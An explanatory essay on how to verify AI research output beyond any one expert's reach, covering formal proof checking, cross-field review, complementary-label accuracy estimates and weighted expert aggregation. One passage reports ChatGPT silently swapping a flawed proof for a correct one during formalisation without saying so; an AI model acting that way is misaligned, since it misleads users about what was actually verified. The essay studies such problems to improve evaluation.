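That mistake would soon come to light, because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it can be true and have a valid proof, like the first formal theorem about Yang–Mills theory. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Of 290 theorems that came with code, Buzzard counts around 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem posed in 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from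 the paper, so the code doesn't prove the conjecture. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" might assume it did.

The next test is whether the code compiles, meaning Lean can process all of it without an error. Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with 13 million lines of code, and Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory compiling it. Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, so few reviewers could repeat such a check without help.

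Reviewers also have to check that the proof takes no illegitimate shortcuts, such as adding an extra axiom, which is an assumption that Lean accepts without proof. Lean has also had a soundness bug, the kind of fault that could let an invalid proof through. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* describes safeguards against both problems. A program called Comparator checked which axioms the proof relied on, and a second, independent kernel checked the proof itself.

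Comparing statements can still be a large job. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the building blocks of a certain kind of algebra. The file containing the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. Only about 5,600 of those lines contain definitions that matter, so a reviewer can ignore the others. Checking those 5,600 lines requires someone who knows both the algebra and Lean, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. A wrong definition would presumably have been likely to make the theorem false.

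The mathematician Terence Tao announced a registry that separates the two kinds of checking. Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, explains that each submission has three main parts:

- a short "challenge file" that states the results in readable Lean code
- a "solution module" that proves them and can be any length
- a description of the results in ordinary language.

Comparator checks mechanically that the solution proves exactly what the challenge file states. A large language model then judges whether the ordinary description appears to match the challenge file. Tao notes that this second check could give different results on different runs, and stresses that Palomar is not a peer-reviewed journal.

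Palomar therefore automates both checks, but only the first comes with a guarantee. The second would have mattered most for Yang–Mills theory. Like a person, a language model might miss a weak statement because every word of the description seems to have a counterpart in the code. The short challenge file should help human reviewers, since it puts what they have to judge in one place.

### When the written proof differs from the checked one

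Even if the formal theorem is the right one, its proof may differ from the one people read. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. That proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0. When asked to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT replaced it, without saying so, with a correct one based on the true factors (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. A user who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

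Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One estimate in the written paper needs information about four extra derivatives (successive rates of change) of a function. The corresponding Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker. Another estimate has a different bound in Lean and a substantially different proof. The researchers accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't say the written proof is wrong, but they argue that its lemmas and arguments still need ordinary peer review.

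They also argue that no computer program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities in ordinary language is harder than any problem that computers can solve. This argument is about a program that must handle all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent a competent reader from comparing one written proof with one Lean file.

These differences matter little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but they matter a lot to someone who wants to reuse part of the written argument or train a model on it as an example of good reasoning. A panel therefore has to decide whether it is labelling the conclusion or the written argument.

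### A proof in an expert's own field

The Yang–Mills committee knew in advance which fields the proof would involve. People who check AI answers don't always know this, because a question in one field may be solved with methods from another.

Henry Yuen, who studies quantum information, described such a case in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026). Parallel repetition concerns games in which players cooperate without communicating. The problem is to determine how quickly their chance of winning every game shrinks as they play more games at once, when no strategy wins a single game with certainty. In 2016 Yuen proved a limit on this chance for players who share quantum particles, but could not prove that it shrinks exponentially. In 2026 OpenAI's model proved that it does, starting from where Yuen's paper had stopped.

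Yuen did not understand the proof at first, though it would be hard to find a better qualified reader. It used tricks that Yuen thought operator theorists and functional analysts, who work in other branches of mathematics, probably knew between them. Yuen presumed the proof was correct, partly because there was a Lean version, and thought checking every calculation might take only an afternoon. But Yuen could not see why anyone would have tried this approach or what else it might prove. Yuen spent an hour questioning ChatGPT and found it frustrating because the replies mixed the vocabularies of several fields. Yuen wanted to hear from "experts who find these calculations familiar".

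OpenAI released the proof as one of a group of results. As Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the company estimated that finding all the solutions would cost about $2,000 at its prices for a publicly available model. For each result, it published a manuscript, a Lean proof and the model's account of its thinking. None of these gave Yuen the missing explanation. The manuscript had many pages of routine preparation and introduced the crucial idea deep in the paper, as if it were obvious.

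If a panel's organisers choose reviewers by the subject of the question, they will invite Yuen and leave out the operator theorist. They could avoid this by choosing some reviewers after reading the answer. The same could happen with the well if the AI predicted drought concentrations using an unusual statistical method. The hydrogeologist could say whether the result was plausible, but a statistician would have to judge whether the method was reliable. Unlike Yuen, the hydrogeologist would have no proof checker and so could not presume that the calculation was valid.

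### Evidence from outside mathematics

Kosmos, a research system from Edison Scientific, does work closer to the advice about the well. Given a dataset and a research goal, some of its agents analyse the data for up to 12 hours while others search the scientific literature, and the system combines their findings in reports. To test it, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three reports and sorted them by whether they came from data analysis, from the literature or from an interpretation that combined the two, which they call synthesis.

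Expert scientists then tried to verify each statement. They marked it "Supported" if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support in the literature, and "Refuted" if they got a different result. They could not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, so they had to look for evidence themselves. The statement counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Kind of statement | Accurate | Number accurate |
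|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

Synthesis statements were much less accurate than the others. Kosmos may make mistakes when it combines evidence, or the evidence may already contain mistakes that carry over into the synthesis. If each synthesis statement relied on one data analysis and one statement from the literature, with independent errors at the rates in the table, both would be right only 70% of the time (0.855 × 0.821). With only 19 synthesis statements, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%, which includes the 70%, so mistakes in the evidence might explain the whole difference. To find out, evaluators would have to grade the evidence separately from the step that combines it.

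One discovery that Mitchener and colleagues describe shows what can go wrong in that step. Kosmos was using measurements of brain chemicals to study why cooling protects the brains of mice. It correctly found that cells seemed to be recycling certain molecules. It then ruled out that they were also making new ones, because it found no strong correlation between the relevant chemicals. But the measurements showed only how much of each chemical was present at one moment, and testing for new production required measuring how fast the cells were making the molecules. A statistician could have confirmed the correlations and a biochemist could have confirmed how cells make the molecules, but the error was in using the correlations to infer whether the cells were making new ones.

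Synthesis statements combine different kinds of evidence, but not always from different academic fields, so the results are only indirect evidence about cross-field claims. They do suggest a weakness in relying on citations. Every statement in a Kosmos report cites a paper or a piece of analysis so that readers can trace it, but a synthesis statement depends on both and on the reasoning that connects them. A reader could follow a citation, find the source accurate and still not know whether the conclusion was justified.

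### Checking the drought claim

The town can borrow the idea of a challenge file, even though no program can prove that a well is safe. Before grading, the panel would write the AI's conclusion as an exact condition, such as "in every year that the town plans for, the filtered water contains no more than 5 micrograms of the pollutant per litre". The words "every year" would prompt the hydrogeologist to think about drought. The specialists would also record the conditions their own verdicts depend on. If the engineer writes that the filter meets the limit only when the well contains less than 50 micrograms per litre, and the hydrogeologist writes that it can reach 60, anyone can see the conflict.

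The panel could then use the committee's question about the first formal theorem, which was whether it could be true without the announced result following. For the well, the panel would ask, "Can you describe a situation in which all three verdicts are right and the water is still unsafe?" Possible answers include a drought or a flood that washes in a different pollutant. None of the three original statements would have ruled out the flood.

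Someone has to be responsible for checking the drought claim. This could be the hydrogeologist and the engineer working together, or a chair with experience of both fields. Suppose the specialists are right 90% of the time, as before, and the town adds an equally accurate, independent check on the claim. When the three parts are sound but the drought claim is false, the panel approves the advice 7% of the time instead of 73%. It also approves sound advice less often, 66% of the time instead of 73%, because the extra check sometimes rejects a true claim.

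This works only for connections that someone has thought of. The committee could compare OpenAI's theorem with a problem that mathematicians and physicists had discussed for decades, so it knew roughly what to look for. A town with an unusual well has no comparable reference, and may discover the next missing condition only when the water changes.

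## What can be measured when each expert can only rule answers out?

Suppose the town reopens its well and several residents fall ill. The cause might be the pollutant in the well, lead from old household pipes, an infection, or carbon monoxide from faulty heaters. Each cause can be recognised by a different specialist, but no one person can choose between all four. A toxicologist who says only that the pollutant is not to blame is giving a complementary label.

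*Learning from Complementary Labels* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2017) introduced these labels to save money. Choosing a picture's category from a long list is slow, but people can quickly answer yes or no about one category. Yin and colleagues use complementary labels for questions that no single expert can answer. Their method estimates how often an AI system is right, even when nobody has established the right answer to most of the questions.

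### The protocol and the estimate

The method needs multiple-choice questions with K options and one specialist for each option. For every question, a computer picks one of the K specialists at random, and that specialist says whether their option is the answer. A yes gives an ordinary label and a no gives a complementary label. The AI system answers the same questions separately.

A health agency might have 400 cases of unexplained illness, each with the same four possible causes. A computer sends each case at random to a specialist in one of those causes. If the specialists never make mistakes, about 100 cases will reach the right specialist, who says yes, and about 300 will reach a wrong one, who says no. Because the choice is random, each of the three wrong causes in a case is equally likely to be the one ruled out.

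Let A be the AI's accuracy and q the share of complementary labels where the AI avoided the ruled-out option. When the AI is right, it always avoids that option. When it is wrong, it has picked one of K − 1 wrong options, so the chance that it picked the ruled-out one is 1 / (K − 1). This means that

1 − q = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

and therefore

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

If the AI avoided the ruled-out option in 276 of the 300 cases, q is 0.92, and the labels caught 24 wrong answers. With four options, the labels catch about one in three wrong answers, so the AI probably got about 72 of the 300 wrong, which gives an estimated accuracy of 0.76. This formula is a special case of a more general one in *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* (2018) for estimating a classifier's average loss, a measure of its errors, from complementary labels.

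The estimate describes the whole set of cases and is little help in judging any one of them. An answer that matches the ruled-out option is certainly wrong, but any other answer has an 83% chance of being right (0.76 / 0.92), only slightly better than the 76% the agency would have assumed anyway.

### How many labels it takes

The variance of the estimate from n complementary labels is (A + K − 2)(1 − A) / n, compared with A(1 − A) / n for n ordinary labels. In the example, the standard error (the typical size of the estimate's random error) is 4.7 percentage points with 300 complementary labels and 2.5 points with 300 ordinary ones. The agency needs n(1 + (K − 2) / A) complementary labels to match the precision of n ordinary ones, or about 1,090 to match 300 in the example.

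That number rises quickly when there are more options or the AI is less accurate. The table shows how many complementary labels it takes to match one ordinary label.

| Options | AI is right 76% of the time | AI is right 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.6 | 11 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 41 |
| 16 | 19.4 | 71 |
| 100 | 130 | 491 |

Yin and colleagues also prove error limits that hold for any sample size, but these are much looser. For the 300 labels in the example, they guarantee with 95% confidence only that the estimate is within about 24 points of the truth.

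The protocol also produces ordinary labels, which the agency should also use. If the AI was right in 72 of the 100 cases where a specialist said yes, the agency has two estimates, 0.72 from the ordinary labels and 0.76 from the complementary ones. Yin and colleagues offer two ways to combine them.

The first is a weighted average that gives more weight to the estimate with the smaller variance. Here the ordinary labels get 52% of the weight, even though there are three times as many complementary labels. The result is 0.74, with a standard error of 3.2 points. The weights depend on the unknown accuracy, so the agency has to estimate them too. Estimating them from the same labels introduces a small bias, which disappears as the number of labels grows.

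The second method is maximum likelihood, which finds the accuracy that makes both sets of results most probable. It also gives 0.74 here. In theory the two methods are nearly equivalent for large samples, and in the experiments they gave almost the same results.

### The experiments

Yin and colleagues first tested the estimates on four standard benchmarks, using small OpenAI models. They compared 300 ordinary labels with 300 complementary ones (120 of each for GPQA, a smaller dataset). The mixture in the last column is the weighted average, for which they assumed K − 1 complementary labels for every ordinary one. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the average estimated standard error after the ±.

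| Benchmark | Options | Whole dataset | Ordinary labels | Complementary labels | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 10 | 78.0 | 78.3 ± 2.4 | 77.0 ± 8.0 | 78.0 ± 1.8 |
| MedQA-USMLE (medical exams) | 4 | 92.7 | 92.9 ± 1.5 | 92.7 ± 2.7 | 91.9 ± 1.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4 | 59.5 | 64.2 ± 4.4 | 59.2 ± 9.4 | 65.1 ± 3.3 |
| MATH-MC (mathematics) | 5 | 44.2 | 47.6 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 7.7 | 44.9 ± 2.4 |
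| MATH-MC, with step-by-step reasoning | 5 | 83.9 | 84.9 ± 2.1 | 80.4 ± 5.0 | 83.9 ± 1.6 |

The mixture had the smallest standard error in every row, as expected, since it used the most labels. Its estimate was on average 1.4 points from the accuracy on the whole dataset, compared with 1.9 for ordinary labels alone. On GPQA, however, it was further away than the estimate from ordinary labels.

The next two datasets were closer to the situation the method is meant for. In one, the AI had to match Japanese financial reports to 16 industries, each of which could have its own analyst. In the other, it sorted abstracts of medical papers by type of disease.

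| Dataset | Ordinary labels | Complementary labels | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 496 financial reports | 19.4 ± 7.1 | 10.8 ± 16.5 | 18.0 ± 6.5 |
| 3,269 financial reports | 21.7 ± 2.9 | 26.6 ± 5.9 | 22.6 ± 2.6 |
| Medical abstracts | 70.4 ± 1.0 | 68.8 ± 1.1 | 69.7 ± 0.7 |

With 16 industries, only one report in 16 reaches the right analyst, so 496 reports give about 31 ordinary labels and 465 complementary ones. The complementary labels alone were not enough to tell whether the AI was doing better than guessing, which would be right 6% of the time. Adding them to the ordinary labels reduced the standard error only from 7.1 to 6.5 points. The method worked much better on the medical abstracts, where the AI was more accurate and there were more labels.

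In all of these experiments, a computer generated the complementary labels from an existing answer key, and no specialists took part. Yin and colleagues describe the tests on financial reports and medical abstracts as a proof of concept, because collecting real tasks beyond any one expert would cost too much. The experiments confirm that the formula works when its assumptions hold, which the proof already guarantees. They don't show whether a cardiologist can reliably say that a disease is not cardiovascular.

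### Using the estimate to design AI agents

Yin and colleagues also used complementary labels to guide ADAS and AFlow, two programs that search for good AI workflows. A workflow might have a language model draft several answers and then choose the most consistent one. The programs normally score each workflow by its accuracy on questions with known answers. Here they scored workflows with complementary labels, again generated from answer keys, for 120 questions per benchmark (88 for GPQA). On GPQA, MATH-MC and the medical abstracts, the workflows the programs found did better than manually designed ones.

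The researchers scored workflows by both q and the estimated accuracy, and reported whichever worked better. With ADAS, q gave a better workflow on GPQA (47.2% against 42.4%) but a worse one on the medical abstracts (61.6% against 67.8%). They attribute this to the larger variance of the estimated accuracy. But the formula only stretches the scale, so both scores rank workflows in the same order on the same labels. The differences more likely come from how the search programs respond to the size of the scores, or from chance.

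None of the comparison workflows came from a search guided by the true answers, so the results show that complementary labels can guide a search, but not how much worse they are than ordinary labels. *CLImage* (Wang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), a study of image classifiers, gives some idea of the difference. It collected complementary labels from people. Choosing a training setting using only those labels lowered the classifiers' final accuracy by up to about 5 points, compared with choosing it using ordinary labels.

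### Simpler ways to use the same specialists

If the agency wants to evaluate only one AI system, it can learn more from the same specialists by asking them about the AI's answers directly. When the AI blames an infection, the agency can ask the infectious-disease doctor whether that is right. A yes or a no is enough to score the answer, so the agency doesn't need complementary labels. With 300 such questions, the standard error is 2.5 points.

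Random questions still have two advantages. A specialist who gets a question at random learns nothing about the AI's answer, so it can't influence the verdict. The agency can also reuse the labels to score any number of other systems, which matters in a search that tries many workflows.

The agency can also get reusable labels by asking different specialists about the same case until one says yes or only one option remains. With four options this takes an average of 2.25 questions per case, so 400 questions would establish the cause of about 178 illnesses. For an AI that is right 76% of the time, the standard error would be 3.2 points, the same as with the random protocol's 100 ordinary and 300 complementary labels combined. For an AI that is right 30% of the time, it would be 3.4 points, compared with 3.9 under the random protocol. The random protocol is therefore most useful when the agency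 can consult only one specialist per case, or when the AI is very accurate.

### When specialists make mistakes

So far the specialists have made no mistakes. Suppose instead that the right specialist wrongly says no 10% of the time, independently of the AI's errors. Of the 100 cases that reach the right specialist, 10 now produce a false complementary label, which rules out the true cause. The AI named the true cause in about 7.6 of those 10 cases, and these correct answers are counted as wrong. The apparent number of wrong answers rises from 24 out of 300 to 31.6 out of 310, and the estimated accuracy falls from 0.76 to 0.69.

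Collecting more labels makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias. The bias is larger for better systems, and a perfect AI would appear to be right only 90% of the time. If the agency knew the share f of complementary labels that were false, it could correct the estimate by subtracting f and dividing the result by 1 − fK. It could estimate f by testing its specialists on cases with an established cause, although those cases may be easier than unsolved ones.

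The size of the bias also depends on which cases the specialists get wrong. If they wrongly say no only when the AI is also wrong, the estimate is 0.77. If they do so only when the AI is right, it is 0.67. The specialists and the AI may well make mistakes on the same cases. *Assessment of Diagnostic Skills in Specialist Examinations Should Include Lessons Learnt* cites research showing that specialists who misdiagnose a serious condition rarely lack detailed knowledge of it. More often, they don't think of it, or something points them towards another diagnosis. A misleading case description could also point an AI towards the wrong diagnosis.

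Mistaken acceptances can do more damage, because most cases reach a wrong specialist. If each wrong specialist says yes 10% of the time, the agency gets 30 false ordinary labels along with its 100 true ones. The accuracy measured on ordinary labels falls from 0.76 to 0.60, while the estimate from complementary labels is unaffected. Surgeons tend to favour their own procedures, and specialists who similarly diagnose their own field's diseases too often would cause this problem.

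Real people sometimes produce false complementary labels. For *CLImage*, paid online workers looked at a photograph with four possible labels and picked any one that was wrong. Depending on the dataset, between 2.8% and 5.2% of the labels they picked were actually right. The rate in the agency's example, 3.2% (10 of 310), falls within that range. The same error rate distorts the accuracy estimate more when there are more options. With ten options and 3.9% false labels, the rate on one of the ten-category datasets, an AI that was right 76% of the time would appear to be right only 50% of the time, because each AI answer that an expert rules out counts as nine wrong ones.

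Yin and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be uncertain or mistaken, and point to research on noisy complementary labels. *Learning from Noisy Complementary Labels with Robust Loss Functions* (Ishiguro, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2022) gives conditions under which such noise does not affect training. In practice, though, the best method in *CLImage* reached only 38% accuracy on the same ten-category dataset with the workers' labels, compared with 64% for the best method with error-free artificial ones. A method designed to resist noise reached only 20%. The researchers found that false labels caused most of the loss in accuracy. These studies are about training classifiers, so the agency would have to adapt their methods to measure an AI's accuracy.

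### When the choice of option is not random

The formula also depends on the computer choosing which option to ask about. The estimate could be badly wrong if the specialists chose instead, even if every label were true and the AI were right 76% of the time. If they ruled out only obviously wrong causes that the AI would never suggest, the AI would avoid every ruled-out option, and its estimated accuracy would be 100%. If they always ruled out the most tempting wrong cause, and the AI chose that cause whenever it was wrong, q would be 0.76 and the estimated accuracy only 28%.

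People prefer to rule out some answers over others. In *CLImage*, workers often ruled out "airplane" and "automobile" on one dataset, and easily recognisable things such as "pizza" on another. In *Learning with Biased Complementary Labels*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2017) give the example of someone who knows monkeys better than prairie dogs and so is more likely to label a meerkat "not a monkey". They use a small set of clear examples (such as ten per category) to estimate how often people rule out each option for each true answer, then adjust the training accordingly.

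Random selection avoids these preferences, but the agency may not be able to consult every specialist equally often. If heating engineers are hard to reach, carbon monoxide will rarely be ruled out. Wang, Ishida and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited*, developed a training method that allows options to be ruled out at different rates and allows several yes-or-no questions per item. It assumes that a given option is equally likely to be ruled out for every item to which it does not apply. The agency would break this assumption if it consulted the heating engineer mainly about illnesses in winter.

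Training can benefit when some wrong options are ruled out more often than others. In *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes*, Mai, Chiang and colleagues (2026) grouped similar pictures and had an AI model choose from only four possible complementary labels for each group, so the label it ruled out gave a clue to the kind of picture. Accuracy rose from 6% to 46% on a dataset with 100 categories. Restricting the labels this way would invalidate the simple accuracy formula, which requires every wrong option to have an equal chance of being ruled out, so labels designed for training may be unsuitable for evaluation.

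### Overlapping fields and missing answers

The protocol assumes that every case has exactly one right answer and that it belongs to one specialist. But residents could have both lead poisoning and an infection. Whichever of the two specialists the computer picked would then correctly say yes, and the agency would mark the AI wrong for naming the other cause. Specialists may also overlook one of the causes. In *Sensitivity for multimorbidity*, general practitioners and psychiatrists watched videos of eight cases. They missed multiple illnesses in 71% of the cases where the patient had more than one, and did worse when a case was not entirely within their own field.

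For overlapping fields, Yin and colleagues point to work on multiple complementary labels, where people rule out several options for the same item. *Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels* (Feng, Kaneko and colleagues, 2019) shows how to train a classifier on such labels. This would help if a toxicologist could exclude both the pollutant and lead. But the method assumes that only one option is correct, so it does not help with a patient who has two illnesses.

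Sometimes none of the listed options is right. Suppose this is true of 10% of the agency's cases and the AI is right in 76% of the others, so its true accuracy over all 400 cases is 68%. The agency would get about 90 yeses and 310 noes, and would estimate the AI's accuracy at 69% from the complementary labels. It would expect the same results if every case had a listed cause, the AI were right in 76% of cases, and the right specialist wrongly said no in 10% of cases. Asking more random questions could not distinguish the two situations. Even asking all four specialists about the same case could produce four noes in either situation.

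A second specialist in each field would help, because they might recognise a cause the first had missed. Adding "none of these" to the list would not be enough, because no specialist could confirm it alone. The agency would first have to rule out every other option.

### Questions without a list of options

Many questions have no fixed list of answers, but Yin and colleagues suggest turning some of them into multiple-choice questions. For example, when a large software service fails, each team of engineers can say whether the fault is in its own component. All the teams judge the same fault, so this differs from splitting a task into smaller ones. Yin and colleagues accept that complementary labels may have no clear meaning for open-ended problems that do not fit this format.

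Even in their example, the fault might come from how two components interact. Each team could then inspect its own component, find nothing wrong and truthfully answer no. Likewise, if the town asked each specialist whether the mistake in the advice about the well was in their own part, all three would say no, and the false drought claim would go unnoticed.

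## How should conflicting verdicts be combined?

An aggregation rule turns several raters' verdicts into one label. The most familiar rule is a majority vote, which works well when the raters are about equally good. Suppose three engineers judge whether a filter suits the contaminated well. If each is right 90% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right 97% of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, generalises this. If voters err independently and all have the same better-than-even chance of being right, larger groups are more accurate, and their accuracy approaches 100% as they grow.

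The town's panel has only one engineer. The hydrogeologist and the toxicologist know a little about filters and are right 60% of the time. A majority of these three is right only 79% of the time, so the town would do better to ask the engineer alone. The other two outvote the engineer when the engineer is right in 14% of all cases, and when the engineer is wrong in fewer than 4%.

### Weighting votes by accuracy

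The town can use all three votes without wasting the engineer's expertise by weighting each vote by the evidence it provides. Suppose that, before anyone votes, the filter is as likely to be suitable as not. The engineer approves 90% of suitable filters and 10% of unsuitable ones, so that approval moves the odds from 1:1 to 9:1. Approval from either of the others multiplies the odds by 1.5 (0.6 / 0.4), and an objection divides them by 1.5. If the engineer approves and the others both object, the odds are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5), or 4:1, so the filter still has an 80% chance of being suitable.

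Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying odds, so this calculation amounts to a weighted vote. Someone who is right with probability p gets a weight of

ln(p / (1 − p)),

and the side with more weight wins. The engineer's weight is 2.20 and the others have 0.41 each, so they can't outvote the engineer even together.

In *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), Nitzan and Paroush looked for the best decision rule for people of unequal ability, such as the heads of production, marketing and personnel who run a firm together. In *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984), Shapley and Grofman explain that weighting each person's vote by the log-odds that they are correct gives the highest possible chance of a correct decision if errors are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand. Each person's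 weight depends only on their own accuracy, so it stays the same when other members join or leave. The last three panels in the table are Shapley and Grofman's examples.

| Members' accuracy | Majority vote | Most accurate member alone | Log-odds weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 60%, 60% | 79% | 90% | 90% |
| 90%, 90%, 60%, 60%, 60% | 88% | 90% | 93% |
| 70%, 60%, 55% | 67% | 70% | 70% |
| 70%, 65%, 60% | 72% | 70% | 72% |

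In the five-member panel, the two best members decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't. In the last panel, the weights are close enough that any two members outweigh the third, so the weighted vote gives the same result as a simple majority.

If the town considers approving an unsuitable filter ten times as bad as rejecting a suitable one, it should approve only when the odds that the filter is suitable are better than 10 to 1. The weights don't change, but the total needed for approval goes up. The engineer's approval gives odds of only 9 to 1, and the other two votes cancel out if they split, so all three members have to approve. The panel then rejects 68% of suitable filters, mostly because of objections from the two members who know little about filters. Nitzan and Paroush's *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* describes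 when the best rule is a simple majority, a lone expert, a weighted vote or a larger majority like this one.

Raters can report how confident they are instead of voting yes or no. Dietrich's *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* extends the result to degrees of belief and other inputs. An engineer who is only 60% sure about an unusual filter could say so, and that judgment would count for less.

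### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

To set the weights, the town has to know how accurate each rater is. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate this without knowing the right answers, using errors in patients' records as an example.

The method works because accurate raters leave a trace in the pattern of agreement. If all three specialists grade the same filters, the engineer will agree with each of the others 58% of the time, while those two agree with each other 52% of the time. For two raters with accuracies p and q and independent errors,

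2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

Three pairs of raters give three equations, and solving them gives accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%. To rule out a second solution, in which every rater is usually wrong, the town has to assume that its specialists are better than chance.

Dawid and Skene's method reaches the answer by repeating two steps, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) writes out in full. The town could start by treating the majority verdict on each filter as correct and counting how often each rater matches it, which gives 82% for the engineer and 76% for each of the others. It then uses these accuracies to recalculate the probability that each filter is suitable, as in the weighted vote, and re-estimates the accuracies from those probabilities. It repeats both steps until the figures stop changing. With enough filters, the accuracies settle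 near 90% for the engineer and 60% for the others. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". However, *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes the result as only locally optimal, so a bad starting point can lead to the wrong estimates.

The full model estimates how often each rater gives each possible verdict for each true answer. It can distinguish a strict toxicologist, who fails many safe answers, from a lenient one, who passes many dangerous ones. But with ten possible scores, it has to estimate 90 error rates per rater. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that the full model often overfits small datasets, treating chance patterns as real. Simpler versions estimate only one or two error rates per rater on a yes-or-no question.

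Even the simplest version needs a lot of data when some raters are barely better than chance. With 1,000 filters, the 52% agreement between the hydrogeologist and the toxicologist has a standard error of 1.6 points. If their agreement were one standard error higher, at 53.6%, the engineer's estimated accuracy would be 80% instead of 90%.

At least three people also have to grade the same thing. Two engineers produce only one agreement rate, which isn't enough to work out how accurate each of them is. The method doesn't work if each specialist grades only their own field.

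Weighting votes by each person's overall accuracy can fail on a mixed panel, because its members are good at different things. Suppose all three specialists grade all three parts of the advice, and each is right 90% of the time in their own field and 60% elsewhere. If the town estimates a single accuracy for each person, all three will look equally accurate and get equal weights, so the weighted vote will be the same as a majority vote.

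*A Worker-Task Specialization Model for Crowdsourcing* (Kim, Lee and Chung, 2021) lets accuracy depend on both the type of rater and the type of task. For example, people who label photographs of athletes may know some sports better than others. The method first groups raters whose answers follow similar patterns, then works out which group to rely on for each type of task. It labelled photographs of athletes and film images more accurately than methods that assume the same people are best at every task. The town's job is easier because it already knows each rater's profession and each criterion's field. It can estimate accuracy separately for each combination, although this leaves less data for each estimate.

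Some models also account for the difficulty of each item. In GLAD, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation* also describes, a rater of ability α judges an item of easiness β correctly with probability 1 / (1 + e^−αβ). This explains why everyone does worse on hard items, but the rater with the highest ability is still the best on every item. GLAD therefore would not help the town recognise that the engineer is the best judge of filters and the toxicologist the best judge of doses.

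### Estimating accuracy with test questions

The town can measure accuracy more directly by including some answers whose faults it already knows. If the engineer grades 50 of these and gets 45 right, the estimated accuracy is 90%, with a standard error of 4 points. This works even if the panel has only one engineer.

Cooke's classical model, described in *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018), is a well-developed version of this idea for experts who estimate quantities. For each quantity, experts give a middle estimate and a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. A hydrogeologist might estimate that the pollutant will reach 55 micrograms per litre in a drought, with a range from 30 to 90. The experts answer both the questions that matter and some test questions, usually about ten, whose answers the organisers know or will soon find out.

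Each expert gets one score for statistical accuracy and one for information. Statistical accuracy is the probability that an expert whose ranges were honest and correct would do at least this badly by chance. On ten questions, about one true value should fall outside the 90% ranges. If three do, the score is 0.07, and if five do, it is 0.002. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, since a range of 1 to 1,000 would nearly always be right but would be useless to the town. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if statistical accuracy is below a cutoff. Statistical accuracy varies much more between experts than information does, so narrow ranges can't make up for poor accuracy.

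Many experts do badly when their estimates are tested. Colson and Cooke looked at 33 studies with about 320 experts, and only 87 of the experts had a statistical accuracy above 0.05. In one study, nine experts with strong credentials estimated what invasive species were costing the Great Lakes region, and their accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 to about one in a billion. An equally weighted average of their estimates scored 0.044, while the weighted combination, which used only two of the experts, scored 0.928. The 0.928 overstates the combination's accuracy because the same 13 test questions were used to set the weights and to calculate the score.

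General-knowledge questions are a poor test of experts, because experts do no better on them than other people, and their results don't predict how well they will do in their own field. Asking experts to rate each other is no substitute for testing them, because those ratings follow experience and publication records rather than performance.

A composite panel should have separate test questions for each field, so that the classical model compares engineers only with engineers instead of weighting all the members at once. In 15 of the 33 studies, one version of the model gave all the weight to a single expert, often because adding anyone else would have made the combination worse. If that happened to the town, it might be left with an engineer and no opinion on groundwater or toxicology. The drought claim would need its own test questions, based on wells where someone had measured the filtered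 water during a drought.

### When raters share mistakes

So far, the raters' errors have been independent. People who trained together, read the same guidelines or believed the same confident explanation from an AI will often make the same mistake. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives a formula for what such a group is worth. If the errors of J equally good experts have a correlation of ρ with each other, their average estimate is as accurate as that of

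J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, three engineers are worth 1.5 independent ones, and no number of engineers is worth more than two.

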